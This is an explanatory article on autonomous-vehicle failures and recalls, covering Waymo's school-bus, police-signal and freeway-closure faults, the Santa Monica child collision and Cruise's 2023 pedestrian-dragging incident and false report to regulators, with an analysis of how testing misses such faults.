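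Through monitoring, Waymo found the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and a corrected version reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, Waymo knew of 12 related citations. The fix came more than six weeks after the first case, whereas Waymo restricted driving near flood-prone roads on the day of the incident. A company can quickly stop its cars from using one type of road, but keeping them away from school buses would mean avoiding many ordinary streets every morning and afternoon.

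Waymo decided on a recall in December, after its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. According to the report, no collisions occurred. Human violation rates help show whether the cars add to the overall danger, but they are a weak defence for a known fault that can recur whenever the same situation arises.

The reported violations continued after the recall. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into nearly 3,000 vehicles to examine whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The update may not have completely removed the original fault, or it may have removed that fault but left others, such as recognising the stop arm too late. NHTSA had not announced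 a conclusion when the article appeared.

A related failure led to another recall in November 2026. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car was involved in a collision. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software has to recognise an instruction to wait and remember it while the officer is out of view. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, and it is too early to judge the result.

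### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that the child stood up and walked to the pavement. NHTSA recorded minor injuries.

Waymo also said its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it would have at 14 mph. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the child a much worse injury. But Waymo published the two speeds without the calculation behind them, so outsiders can't check how the model driver reacted.

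NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough before the child appeared, given the school, the time of day and the other children nearby. The comparison with an attentive driver doesn't measure that caution, because both drivers start at the same speed. A careful human who noticed the children and the double-parked SUV might already have slowed down.

The published speeds give a rough idea of how much this matters. With constant braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. A car that brakes from *v*₀ to *v*₁ before contact could have stopped in the same distance from

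*v* = √(*v*₀² − *v*₁²)

If the contact speed really was close to 6 mph, the Waymo car could have stopped in time from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph, so arriving slightly more than 1 mph slower could have prevented the collision. The modeled human driver would have had to approach at √(17² − 14²), or about 10 mph. Both figures assume that the child would have appeared at the same distance from the car and moved in the same way. On those assumptions, a human with ordinary reactions could have done better than the robotaxi by approaching at 10 mph.

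Waymo announced no change to the software in its account of the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, which recommends changes after accidents, also opened an investigation. It is too early to call the approach speed a defect, but the crash shows that collision tests don't evaluate the choice of approach speed if they begin when the danger appears.

### Cruise in October 2023

In Cruise's best-known failure, a driverless car dragged a pedestrian it had already run over. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

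Cruise said in its recall report that the software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor side impact is reasonable, since it clears the road, but with a person under the car the only safe response was to stay still. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software to keep them stationary after a crash of this kind.

In Santa Monica, Waymo's car also pulled over after the collision, but the child had already walked away. A fixed rule for every crash would therefore be a poor solution, and the car needs to know where the person is before it moves.

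California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but internet trouble had probably interrupted it. The staff hadn't said that the car had dragged the woman. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility toward regulators more than a deliberate plan to deceive them.

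Cruise also left the dragging out of a crash report to NHTSA. It agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024. In November it admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month. Cruise never returned to driverless passenger service, so its software fix was never really tested on the street.

The omission made the safety problem worse because regulators depend on companies for most of their evidence. A regulator that knew only about the first impact would ask whether the car braked in time, but would have no reason to investigate why the car moved again.

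### Sorting the causes

Testing may miss a failure because the tests didn't include the situation, or because they included it but scored the car's response wrongly. Some failures arise only when many cars operate together, and others return because the first fix was too narrow. The table gives the most likely explanation for each case.

| Case | Most likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway closures, April and May 2026 | Closures not recognised, or ranked below other hazards | Waymo's recall report |
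| Freeway closures, October and November 2026 | June fix too narrow | Inference from the repeated incidents |
| San Francisco power cut | Too many simultaneous requests across the fleet | Waymo's account |
| Flooded roads | Water detected but its danger scored too low | Inference from Waymo's recall report |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Clearing the way ranked above staying stopped | Waymo's recall report |
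| School buses, after the recall | Fix too narrow or incomplete | Inference, with NHTSA's inquiry open |
| Officer hidden from view | Situation missing from tests | Inference |
| Child in Santa Monica | Possibly too little weight on slowing down in advance | Inference, with investigations open |
| Cruise crash, 2023 | Crash misidentified, probably because tests lacked a similar one | First part from Cruise, second part inference |

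Outsiders find it hardest to tell whether testing left out a situation or included it but scored the car's response wrongly, because companies don't publish their full test sets. Waymo's spokeswoman wouldn't tell TTNews whether the company had simulated stopped school buses or mass power cuts. The two failures need different fixes. If floods were missing, Waymo should add them to its simulations. If the simulations already included floods but gave a good score to any car that got through slowly, adding thousands more floods would only reinforce the mistake.

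Fleet failures need a different kind of test, one that simulates hundreds of cars at once, along with the remote staff, their workload and the traffic that stationary cars hold up. Engineers could then increase the number of requests for help until staff could no longer keep up with the queue, and so learn in advance how large an emergency the service could handle.

To find out whether a fix is too narrow, engineers should test it on situations they didn't use to develop it. For freeway closures, these could include missing cones, trucks without signs, police slowing the traffic, and lanes that close while the car is approaching. If the software handled 300 independent closures without entering one, Waymo could be 95% confident that it would enter fewer than 1% of similar closures. Testing 300 variants of the Burlingame closure wouldn't be enough, because they would share most of their features.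 Even a 1% failure rate would be too high for a large fleet, because cars that encountered 1,000 closures a week would enter about ten of them.
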